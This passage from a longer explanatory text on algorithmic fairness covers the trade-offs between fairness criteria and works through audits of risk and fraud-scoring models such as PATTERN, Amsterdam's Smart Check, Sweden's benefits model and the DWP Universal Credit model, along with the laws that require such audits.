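Ratios can mislead too. American employment regulators treat a selection rate below 80% of the most favored group's as evidence of adverse impact, a "four-fifths rule" described in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (2026). The bank approves 93.4% of reliable applicants in group H and 98% in group L, a ratio of 0.95, which would easily pass such a rule. But it refuses reliable applicants in group H 3.3 times as often as those in group L. A sensible tolerance would therefore limit both the difference and the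 ratio, and would measure the harmful outcome, which here is refusal.

The data can also hide a disparity. The same 2026 paper reports a study by Sariola and colleagues in which resampling hiring data to equalize base rates appeared to produce parity on the usual measures, but data from an audit study still showed an absolute disparity of about 10%.

Bell and colleagues recommend consulting stakeholders and experts to choose the tolerance in advance, and accept that it depends on the use. A 5-point gap in offers of tutoring is easier to defend than the same gap in wrongful detention. Their guidance is reasonable, but it makes the size of the tolerance a moral choice.

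### The trade-off curve

Benger and Ligett's 2025 paper on mapping the trade-offs measures how far a score departs from each criterion, rather than treating each as pass or fail. It uses mutual information, the average amount by which learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another. Mutual information is given here in bits, where one bit is the information in a fair coin toss.

- The departure from separation is I(A; S | Y), the information that the score gives about a person's group once the outcome is known.
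- The departure from sufficiency is I(A; Y | S), the information that the outcome gives about a person's group once the score is known.

Each is zero exactly when its criterion holds. Adding up the information that score and outcome together give about group, in either order, produces an identity:

I(A; Y | S) − I(A; S | Y) = I(A; Y) − I(A; S).

The same formulas apply to decisions. In the bank's two equally large groups, the outcome carries 0.073 bits of information about group, and the decision from the 80% test carries 0.024. The test satisfies separation, so its departure from sufficiency is 0.073 − 0.024 = 0.049 bits. The next table compares this test with the stricter cut-off for group L that gave both groups a PPV of 80%.

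| Bank's rule | Departure from separation | Departure from sufficiency |
|---|---|---|
| The 80% test for everyone | 0 | 0.049 |
| Stricter cut-off for group L | 0.082 | 0.003 |
| One of these rules, chosen at random and recorded | 0.041 | 0.026 |

The last row shows why the curve of best combinations is convex. The bank can reach any point on the straight line between two rules by choosing between them at random and recording which one it used, so the curve never bulges above that line. Benger and Ligett prove that when the file reveals group membership, the curve also never rises, and it reaches zero departure from sufficiency. The curve flattens toward that end, so a bank that starts with full sufficiency may gain a lot of separation by giving up a little sufficiency.

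They warn that an average of this kind gives little weight to small groups. If group L made up only 5% of applicants, the test's departure from sufficiency would fall from 0.049 to 0.009 bits, though the PPVs would still be 80% and 50%.

Two 2026 papers map the trade-off between fairness and usefulness. *Separation-Utility Pareto Frontier* (2026) uses the same measure of separation and proves that reaching the best combinations generally requires randomization, but never among more than two fixed rules. *Fairness vs Performance* (2026) considers a wider range of fairness measures and finds that the best rules are thresholds that differ by group, sometimes favoring people with a lower chance of success. Its frontier, the set of best achievable trade-offs, depends on the population, the gains and losses, and the fairness measure, but not on whether developers intervene before, during or after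 training.

Smola and Smola calculate how much predictive signal remains if a bank wants both independence and separation to hold approximately. For a yes-or-no decision, let ε be the gap in selection rates, and let ρ be the larger of the gaps in false positive and true positive rates. Then in each group

|true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ (ε + ρ) / |p_H − p_L|.

The 80% test lies exactly on this limit. Its error rates are equal and its signal is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, which matches the 18-point gap in refusal rates divided by 0.3 (0.18/0.3 = 0.6). If the bank lent to a random half of applicants regardless of their test results and used the test for the rest, the signal and the gap in refusal rates would both halve. Under separation, a more informative test therefore widens the gap in selection rates, even though it reduces the conflict between separation and calibration.

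Smola and Smola tested the limit on two income datasets and COMPAS. Most methods for learning fair features retained much less signal than the limit, but a simple program that chose random thresholds for each group reached it. In all 30 tests, the group that was harder to predict lost no signal under exact separation. Relaxing separation added signal only for the other group.

### Leaving out group membership

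People often try to make a model fair by removing group membership from it. This changes little if the rest of the file reveals a person's group. Otherwise, it may make sufficiency impossible, as in the extreme case of a blank file.

Suppose the bank's file contains only the result of the 80% test, not the applicant's group. The best score the bank can then give everyone who fails is 68%, their overall default rate (560/820). But among people with this score, 80% of those in group H default, compared with 50% of those in group L. The test result carries 0.024 bits about group, less than the 0.073 bits the outcome carries, so by the identity above, no score based on this file alone can satisfy sufficiency. If the file also includes group membership, the bank can satisfy sufficiency by using the four calibrated scores.

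Benger and Ligett point out that processing a score further cannot restore the missing information or increase the departure from separation. Removing information therefore tends to favor separation at the expense of sufficiency.

Reich and Vijaykumar compared their adjusted loan scores with scores from a model that left out sensitive data. That model approved 60.3% of more educated reliable payers and 51.8% of less educated ones, versus 72.7% of each group under the adjusted scores. It also cost the lender more. The comparison exaggerates the effect of omitting group membership alone, because the restricted model had about 800 variables instead of more than 2,000.

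Some developers go further and train a model so that nobody can recover a person's group from its internal representation, the numbers it computes from the person's file before making a prediction. Parikh, Petersen and colleagues distinguish two versions of this goal in *Is Invariance All You Need for Algorithmic Fairness?* (2026). The decisions satisfy independence if the representation has the same distribution in every group, and separation if the distribution is the same across groups only among people with the same outcome.

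The first version makes some wrong decisions unavoidable when base rates differ. If the bank refuses a share q of each group, at least |q − p| of the decisions in a group with base rate p must be wrong. The shares of wrong decisions in groups H and L therefore add up to at least 30 percentage points, the difference between their base rates.

The second version avoids that limit but still conflicts with sufficiency. These are the results on the Adult dataset, where the task is to predict income from census records.

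| Training | AUC | Gap in selection rates | Equalized-odds gap | Gap in PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.18 |
| Same distribution in every group | 0.79 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.49 |
| Same distribution within each outcome | 0.86 | 0.17 | 0.08 | 0.40 |

None of these models received group membership as an input, but separate classifiers could easily recover it from the ordinary model's representation. Removing this information within each outcome brought the model much closer to separation and reduced accuracy slightly, but more than doubled the PPV gap. On Dutch census data, the same method reduced the equalized-odds gap from 0.05 to 0.03 and raised the PPV gap from 0.27 to 0.34. On data about crime in US communities, both gaps grew.

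These results temper Bell and colleagues' optimism, because they come from trained models rather than lists chosen with knowledge of the outcomes. Parikh and colleagues were not trying to keep PPV equal, so their results do not directly contradict that optimism. In some experiments they artificially widened the difference in base rates, so the direction of the changes is more informative than their size.

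## Audits of deployed systems up to 2026

An audit tests a system that an agency already uses, with data on people the system has scored or could have scored. The auditor needs each person's score or decision, later outcome, and group. Agencies often lack one of these or refuse to release it. Auditors also disagree about which criterion to apply, and their choice can change whether they judge the same system fair.

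### From records to rates

PATTERN, the risk score used in US federal prisons, is a good worked example because its auditors publish their counts. The score adds up points for factors such as age, criminal history, misconduct in prison and completed courses. The First Step Act of 2018 requires an annual review, and the fourth is the National Institute of Justice's *2023 Review and Revalidation of the First Step Act Risk Assessment Tool* (2024).

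The audit analyzes 35,136 men and, separately, 5,157 women who left federal prison in the year to September 2019. The outcome is a new arrest or a return to federal custody within three years. The threshold is the line between low and medium risk. Eligible men above it earn 10 days of credit toward early release for every 30 days of successful participation in prison programs. Those below it can earn 15 days if a second score, for violent crime, also puts them at lower risk.

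All these men had left prison, so the auditors could observe what they did next, which is impossible for defendants whom a judge keeps in jail. Prisons began using PATTERN only in January 2020, and the auditors calculated the scores from older records, so the scores did not influence when these men left.

The next step is to cross-tabulate decisions and outcomes in each group and calculate the rates. These are the counts for three of the five groups in the review. "New arrest" includes a return to custody.

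| | White men | Black men | Asian men |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher risk, new arrest | 2,958 | 5,715 | 101 |
| Higher risk, no new arrest | 1,172 | 2,994 | 50 |
| Lower risk, new arrest | 1,736 | 1,662 | 60 |
| Lower risk, no new arrest | 5,003 | 4,379 | 371 |
| False positive rate | 19% | 41% | 12% |
| False negative rate | 37% | 23% | 37% |
| PPV | 72% | 66% | 67% |
| FOR | 26% | 28% | 14% |

The decision violates both separation and sufficiency. Black men with no new arrest were twice as likely as white men with no new arrest to be in the higher-risk group, and a higher-risk label was correct less often for Black men.

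An auditor who has the scores should also draw a calibration curve for each group, plotting the share of people with the outcome at each score. If the scores satisfy sufficiency, the curves coincide. PATTERN's four risk categories give a coarse version of these curves.

| Category | White men with a new arrest | Black men with a new arrest |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum | 12% | 7% |
| Low | 32% | 30% |
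| Medium | 63% | 55% |
| High | 80% | 76% |

In every category, Black men were less likely than white men to have a new arrest. Yet their FOR, which combines the bottom two categories, was slightly higher. This is another instance of Simpson's paradox, and it arises because 90% of lower-risk Black men were in the low category rather than the minimum one, compared with 68% of lower-risk white men. An auditor who looked only at FOR would conclude that the lower-risk label was too lenient toward Black men, although both categories within it were too strict toward them.

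### Sampling error

The PPV for Asian men is 4.7 points below the one for white men, but it comes from only 151 people. The standard error of a share x among n people is √(x(1 − x)/n). For Asian men it is √(0.669 × 0.331/151), or 3.8 points, and for white men, with 4,130 people above the line, it is 0.7 points. The standard error of the gap combines the two:

√(3.8² + 0.7²) ≈ 3.9 points.

The 95% confidence interval for the difference (1.96 standard errors either side) runs from about −3 to 12 points. The data are therefore compatible with the label being anywhere from slightly more reliable to much less reliable for Asian men than for white men. With the same percentages, the auditors would have needed about 415 Asian men above the line, nearly three times as many as they had, for the interval to exclude zero.

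The gap between white and Black men is only slightly larger, at 6.0 points, but its interval runs from 4.3 to 7.7 because both groups are large, so chance is a poor explanation for it. For Asian women, the PPV is 91% (10 of 11 people), and one different outcome would have changed it by 9 points. The National Institute of Justice marks results based on fewer than 30 people in any cell of the table.

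Two groups may fare differently even when the interval for the gap between them includes zero, and a large enough sample can produce an interval that excludes zero when the gap is trivial. An auditor who compares four rates across five groups is also likely to find at least one "significant" gap by chance. It therefore helps to choose the main comparison in advance and to report the size of each gap with its interval.

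### Guessing people's groups

Many agencies never ask people about their ethnicity or religion, and people who are asked may decline to answer. Auditors sometimes guess these traits, for example from surnames and addresses. If the mistakes are unrelated to the system's decisions, guessing makes gaps look smaller. Suppose that the false positive rates in two equally large groups are 40% and 20%, and the auditor guesses correctly for 80% of each. The first guessed group then has a rate of 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 20% = 36%, and the second has a rate of 24%, so the auditor measures a gap of 12 points instead of 20.

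The auditor can correct for this by dividing the gap by 0.6, the difference between the shares of right and wrong guesses. That also divides the standard error by 0.6, so the audit needs nearly three times as many people for the same precision. The correction requires knowing how accurate the guesses are, and it fails if wrong guesses are related to decisions.

Guessing people's groups from their addresses can easily cause such a failure. Suppose two groups each contain 1,000 harmless people. Half of group 1 live in a segregated district, where the system wrongly flags 30% of them. The other half live elsewhere, as does all of group 2, and the system wrongly flags 10% of people there. The true rates are therefore 20% for group 1 and 10% for group 2. An auditor who assigns everyone in the district to group 1 and everyone else to group 2 will calculate 30% and 10%, doubling the gap, even though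 75% of people are assigned to the correct group.

### One prison score, opposite verdicts

The National Institute of Justice considered several fairness criteria for PATTERN and gave priority to differential prediction, Cleary's approach from 1966. It explained that the criteria cannot all be met at once and that differential prediction has the most support among specialists in risk assessment. With the general score held constant, Black men were 6.6 percentage points less likely than white men to have a new arrest, Hispanic men were 4.3 points less likely, and Native American men were 12.5 points more likely. Relative to white men, the score therefore overstates risk for Black and Hispanic men and understates it for Native American men.

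Comparing false positive rates would have led to a different conclusion. The rate is 41% for both Black and Native American men, about twice that for white men. An auditor who cared only about separation would find the scores equally unfair to both groups, even though meeting sufficiency would mean lowering one group's scores and raising the other's.

The criteria also conflict for the violence score. Among men with no new arrest for violence, 47% of Black men and 29% of white men scored above the cutoff, which suggests that the score is too harsh on Black men. But at the same score, Black men were 4.9 percentage points more likely than white men to be arrested for violence, which suggests that the score is too lenient on them.

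For the general score, a higher threshold for Black men would reduce several disparities at once. If prisons moved a random five sixths of medium-risk Black men into the lower-risk group, the false positive rate for Black men would fall to 19% and their PPV would rise to 73%, both close to the figures for white men. The share of Black men above the threshold would fall from 59% to 35%, compared with 38% of white men. But their false negative rate would reach 49%, against 37% for white men, and their FOR would reach 38%, against 26%. Prisons would also be using race to decide who can leave early.

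The government has not done this. In 2022 the attorney general changed the thresholds for everyone, which reduced the racial disparity in who scores above them. The National Institute of Justice calls differential prediction its leading concern and has added a statistician to the team. The Bureau of Prisons has begun work on recording reconvictions, which might replace arrests as the outcome. Yet the overstatement of Black men's risk was larger in the fourth review than in earlier ones. As of January 2026, the Bureau's official list of reports under the act, *AG Reports on FSA*, contained no later review of PATTERN.

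### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair model

Amsterdam tried to build fairness into a model before relying on it. The model, Smart Check, scored welfare applications and sent the riskiest to an investigator, who could demand bank statements or visit the applicant's home. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and reject a larger share of those it investigated. The model used 15 pieces of information about each applicant, excluding gender, nationality and ethnicity. In *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, the nonprofit newsroom Lighthouse Reports describes how it and its partners analyzed the results. Data protection law prevented the city from releasing individual records, so its staff ran the journalists' tests and sent back totals.

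The first model gave the following results. "Wrongly flagged" means that the application did not need investigation.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged (1 − PPV) | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation (FPR) | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |

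The second measure was worse for Dutch applicants, because a larger share of their flags were mistakes. The other three were worse for non-Dutch applicants. These figures imply that the groups' base rates were 47% and 60%.

Amsterdam chose the last measure, the false positive share, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigation evenly. It rejected the second because it thought that measure gave too much weight to the model's efficiency. Equalizing the false positive share gives groups the same number of mistakes per head, but it does not produce separation, because the share equals FPR × (1 − base rate). If the share had been 13.7% in both groups, a non-Dutch applicant with nothing to investigate would have had a 34% chance of being flagged, compared with 26% for a Dutch one.

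To reduce the disparity, the city gave more weight in training to past cases of Western applicants who had needed investigation and non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This almost equalized the false positive share between Western and non-Western nationals. However, the gap in the share of flags that were wrong grew substantially, as did the gap in false positive rates between full-time parents and other applicants.

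Lighthouse Reports describes such trade-offs as mathematically guaranteed, so that narrowing the gap in false positive rates always widens the gap in wrong flags, in selection rates, or in both. This claim is stronger than the impossibility theorems, which rule out only meeting all the conditions exactly. For example, moving Black men into PATTERN's lower-risk group would narrow all three gaps, but false negative rates would no longer be equal. Amsterdam's trade-off did occur, but it resulted from the particular model and correction used there.

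Amsterdam then piloted the corrected model on all incoming applications from June to August 2023. The city wrote in the national algorithm register that its analysis had found more equal treatment than under existing practice on almost all sensitive characteristics. In the pilot, however, the disparities mostly reversed. Dutch applicants were more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch applicants, and women were 22% more likely to be wrongly flagged than men.

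One reason for Smart Check's poor performance may be that its training data came from past investigations. More than half of those cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers had flagged only about 7% of welfare recipients. With a threshold suited to the training data, the model flagged too many people. A higher threshold would have fixed that, but the choice of threshold does not explain why the bias changed direction. Smart Check increased the number of investigations and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved one. Amsterdam shelved it in November 2023.

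### Sweden's fairness test

The Swedish Social Insurance Agency used a model to choose which parents to investigate among those claiming benefits for days at home with a sick child. The agency refused to give journalists its data, so Lighthouse Reports' *How we investigated Sweden’s Suspicion Machine* uses records from the agency's supervisory body, covering 6,129 investigations in 2017. The agency had selected 1,047 of these cases at random, and the model had selected the other 5,082.

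The random cases make a full audit possible because they provide an estimate of how many people in each group made mistakes on their claims, including people the model would never have selected. Combining that estimate with the cases the model selected gives all four cells of the table for the 977,730 people who applied.

| Groups compared | Ratio of selection rates | Ratio of false positive rates | Ratio of PPVs |
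|---|---|---|---|
| Women to men | over 1.5 | over 1.7 | 0.93 |
| Foreign to Swedish background | almost 2.5 | 2.4 | 1.20 |
| No degree to degree | 3.3 | over 3 | 1.19 |
| Below to above median income | 3.0 | over 3 | 1.09 |

The model was worse for women by both measures of error. In the other three comparisons, which group fared worse depends on the criterion. For example, among people who had made no mistake, those with a foreign background were 2.4 times as likely to be investigated as those with a Swedish background, but investigations of people with a Swedish background were more likely to be unjustified.

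Lighthouse Reports used bootstrapping to check whether these gaps could be due to chance. It drew 10,000 new samples from the data, each the same size as the original, and counted how often a gap changed direction. The model selected only about one applicant in 200, so the false positive rates were very low, and every group would have passed a test with a tolerance of five percentage points despite these ratios.

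Swedish officials had already disagreed about the criterion. The supervisory body compared each group's share of the mistakes in the random sample with its share of the mistakes the model found. These shares match only if the model finds the same proportion of mistakes in every group, which is Cole's condition from 1973. In 2018 the supervisory body concluded that the model did not ensure equal treatment. The agency questioned whether this comparison was an accepted test, and later designed its own.

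The agency's test has two steps. The first compares a group's share of the people the model selects with its share of the random sample. A group fails if its share doubles, halves, or changes by more than 30 percentage points. Women were 56% of the random sample, so the model could have selected more than three women for every man and still passed. The second step applies only to groups that fail the first. It compares a group's share of the people selected with its share of the correct selections, and allows a difference of 10 percentage points.

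The second step resembles predictive parity but is far weaker for small groups. If a group makes up 10% of the people selected and all of those selections are wrong, its share of correct selections is zero. The two shares differ by exactly 10 points, so the group passes. When Lighthouse Reports applied the test to the 2017 data, only the group with higher education failed the first step and every group passed the second, so the agency could have kept using the model unchanged.

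The agency did not dispute the journalists' analysis, but argued that selection is no disadvantage because a human investigator makes the final decision. This is hard to accept, because an investigation can itself delay benefits and intrude on people's lives. The Swedish data protection authority began an inspection in June 2025, and the agency stopped using the model during the inspection. The authority closed the case in November without ruling on whether the model discriminated, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. The agency said it had suspended the model to assess it against the EU's AI Act, and had no plans to resume using it because employers now report absences directly.

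### Britain's consistency rule

In Britain, the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) uses a model to look for fraud in requests for advances on Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. Staff review the requests that the model scores as high-risk, along with some chosen at random. They do not see the scores, so they cannot assume that every request is suspicious. DWP's *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares groups by how often the model referred their requests and how often staff then refused the referred requests. The department counts a refusal as a correct referral, so the second comparison is a ratio of PPVs.

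| Group, and the group it is compared with | Ratio of referral rates | Ratio of PPVs |
|---|---|---|
| Aged 16–24, with 35–44 | 1.67 | 1.21 |
| Aged 45–54, with 35–44 | 1.35 | 0.86 |
| Aged 55–65, with 35–44 | 2.80 | 0.58 |
| Non-UK nationals, with UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 |
| Couples, with single claimants | 0.83 | 0.24 |
| People reporting an illness, with others | 0.37 | 0.55 |

DWP considered a result good if both ratios were above 1 or both were below it, reasoning that a group with more referrals should also have more correct ones. It did not require either ratio to equal 1. By this rule it approved the results for couples and for people reporting an illness, and found fault with those for older claimants and non-UK nationals.

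Predictive parity would reverse three of these results. Under the department's rule, the disparity for non-UK nationals was unacceptable, but their PPV was almost the same as for UK nationals. This was the smallest PPV gap in the table, and it was not statistically significant. The disparities for couples and for people reporting an illness were acceptable under the rule, but these groups had the two largest PPV gaps. A referral was only about a quarter as likely to be correct for couples as for single claimants, and only about half as likely for people reporting an illness as for others.

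The result for non-UK nationals would clearly fail Amsterdam's criterion. They were 2.27 times as likely to be referred, and their referrals were no more likely to be correct, so wrong referrals, as a share of all requests, must have been at least 2.27 times as common for them. Claimants aged 55 to 65 had 1.6 times as many correct referrals per request as those aged 35 to 44 (2.80 × 0.58), but more than 2.8 times as many wrong ones.

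The analysis does not compare FPR, FNR or FOR across groups. But DWP staff already review a random sample of the requests that the model classifies as low-risk, so DWP could estimate FOR wherever it knows people's groups and the sample is large enough.

The UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) often does not know claimants' protected characteristics, because they can decline to answer questions about characteristics such as ethnicity. It analyzes a characteristic only if at least 70% of the relevant claimants have answered. The response rate among high-risk claimants was below that threshold, so age was the only legally protected characteristic in the published analysis. *What is the cost of DWP’s UC anti-fraud algorithm?* (Trendall, 2026) quotes Amnesty International's complaint that DWP may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". A minimum response rate is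 a sensible precaution, but it leaves the department without evidence that the model treats ethnic groups or disabled people fairly.

DWP found minimal concerns of discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it to reduce the disparities by age and nationality. In August 2026 the Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens in Britain, closed an inquiry into possible discrimination by nationality. IMA's *DWP’s fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026) gives as one reason that the model does not use nationality. That is weak reassurance, because the model still referred non-UK nationals more than twice as often. Smart Check also produced disparities without using nationality.

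In October 2026, an opposition MP asked the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) for referral and outcome rates by protected characteristic. The department replied, in UK Parliament's *Social Security Benefits* (2026), that it does not use machine learning to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, and gave no rates. A month later, IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026) reported that the department was testing another model, which selects existing claims for review.

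### What the law asks for

New York City's Local Law 144 has required bias audits of certain automated hiring tools since 2023. The auditor calculates the share of applicants that the tool selects in each racial or ethnic group and for each sex, then divides each share by that of the group selected most often. This tests independence, so a tool can pass while violating both separation and sufficiency. The test is practical because it needs no outcome data, and employers don't know how well the applicants they rejected would have done the job.

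A single selection rate for a whole tool can also hide disparities. *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* (Dunham, 2026) reports a Stanford study of 4 million applications to 1,700 positions, all screened by one vendor's software. The researchers applied the four-fifths rule to each position separately and found that 26% of Black applicants and 15% of Asian applicants had applied for at least one position where the software failed the rule for their group. Selecting them at the most favored group's rate would have advanced about 40,000 more applications.

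Combining positions can hide such gaps. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white applicants apply for warehouse jobs, and the same numbers apply for finance jobs. The software selects 60% of Black applicants for the warehouse and 20% for finance, and 40% of white applicants for each. Both groups have an overall selection rate of 40%, but the software fails the four-fifths rule for both jobs, disadvantaging white applicants for the warehouse and Black applicants for finance.

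Auditing each position separately means smaller samples, however, and the four-fifths rule alone doesn't account for chance. If software selects 30% of applicants from every group overall, a position with 100 Black and 1,000 white applicants still has roughly a 10% chance of failing the rule to the disadvantage of Black applicants. Across 1,700 positions, this could produce many false alarms unless auditors also use confidence intervals.

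In US employment law, a disparate-impact case challenges a neutral-looking practice that disadvantages a protected group. Showing unequal selection rates is only the first step. The employer can respond by showing that the practice is job-related and necessary, and the link between score and performance becomes important only at that stage. An executive order of April 2025 made disparate-impact enforcement a low priority for federal agencies, and in December 2025 the Justice Department removed disparate-impact liability from its civil rights rules for recipients of federal money. Neither change repealed the employment statute, so applicants can still sue. Dunham describes one such case against the software company Workday, in which the judge has ruled that federal discrimination law can treat Workday as an employer because it screens applicants for its clients.

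As adopted in 2024, the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to examine their data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to take measures to detect, prevent and reduce them. High-risk systems include many used for hiring, credit scoring and public benefits. The Act does not name a fairness criterion, so a provider could measure separation, sufficiency or something else, as long as it can justify the choice.

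The act also makes an exception that lets providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data, such as ethnicity or health, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only if it is strictly necessary and other data, including synthetic or anonymized data, would not work. They must restrict access, must not pass the data to others, and must delete it once they have corrected the bias or no longer need it. This exception would let providers audit a system by ethnicity without guessing people's ethnicity, though they still have to obtain the data.

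Some organizations that use high-risk systems, including public authorities, will also have to assess the effects on fundamental rights, identifying the groups affected, the risks to them and how people can seek redress. These duties do not yet apply. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk rules to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into products that already have their own safety rules.

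### Auditing the objective

All these audits take the system's purpose as given. Ragnedda and Ruiu object that this lets an agency make a political choice about what to predict, present it as a technical target, and then cite a successful audit to defend it. They call this "bias laundering". A welfare fraud score could meet any statistical criterion and still serve a needlessly punitive policy. They want audits to examine who defined the problem, who controls the system, who benefits from it, who is harmed by its errors, and who can contest a decision. They also want affected people to have a say in the objective before deployment.

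The Amsterdam model predicted whether a caseworker would consider an application worth investigating, and the city admitted that this label was open to interpretation. Equal error rates measured against that label would not have guaranteed equal treatment of people whose applications were correct, for the same reason that a health-care score can predict costs accurately and still underestimate illness.

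One reply is that broad questions are easier to answer in one's own favor than narrow ones. In its assessment, DWP already looked beyond statistics to the model's purpose, the human review and the effect on claimants, whose median delay was one day, and it used these points to justify continuing despite the disparities. The assessment's table of ratios at least gives outsiders a basis for disagreeing. Ragnedda and Ruiu do not want to abandon such figures, and their questions would be most useful if someone other than the operator answered them.

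Ordinary performance figures can also cast doubt on an objective. Amsterdam abandoned its model partly because the model did not achieve its purpose. In Britain, DWP told MPs that its model had directly saved less than £5 million over three years, by identifying about 7,000 requests that staff then refused. Whether that saving justifies the burden on everyone else depends on how many legitimate claimants the model also referred, which the ratios in the fairness assessment do not show.
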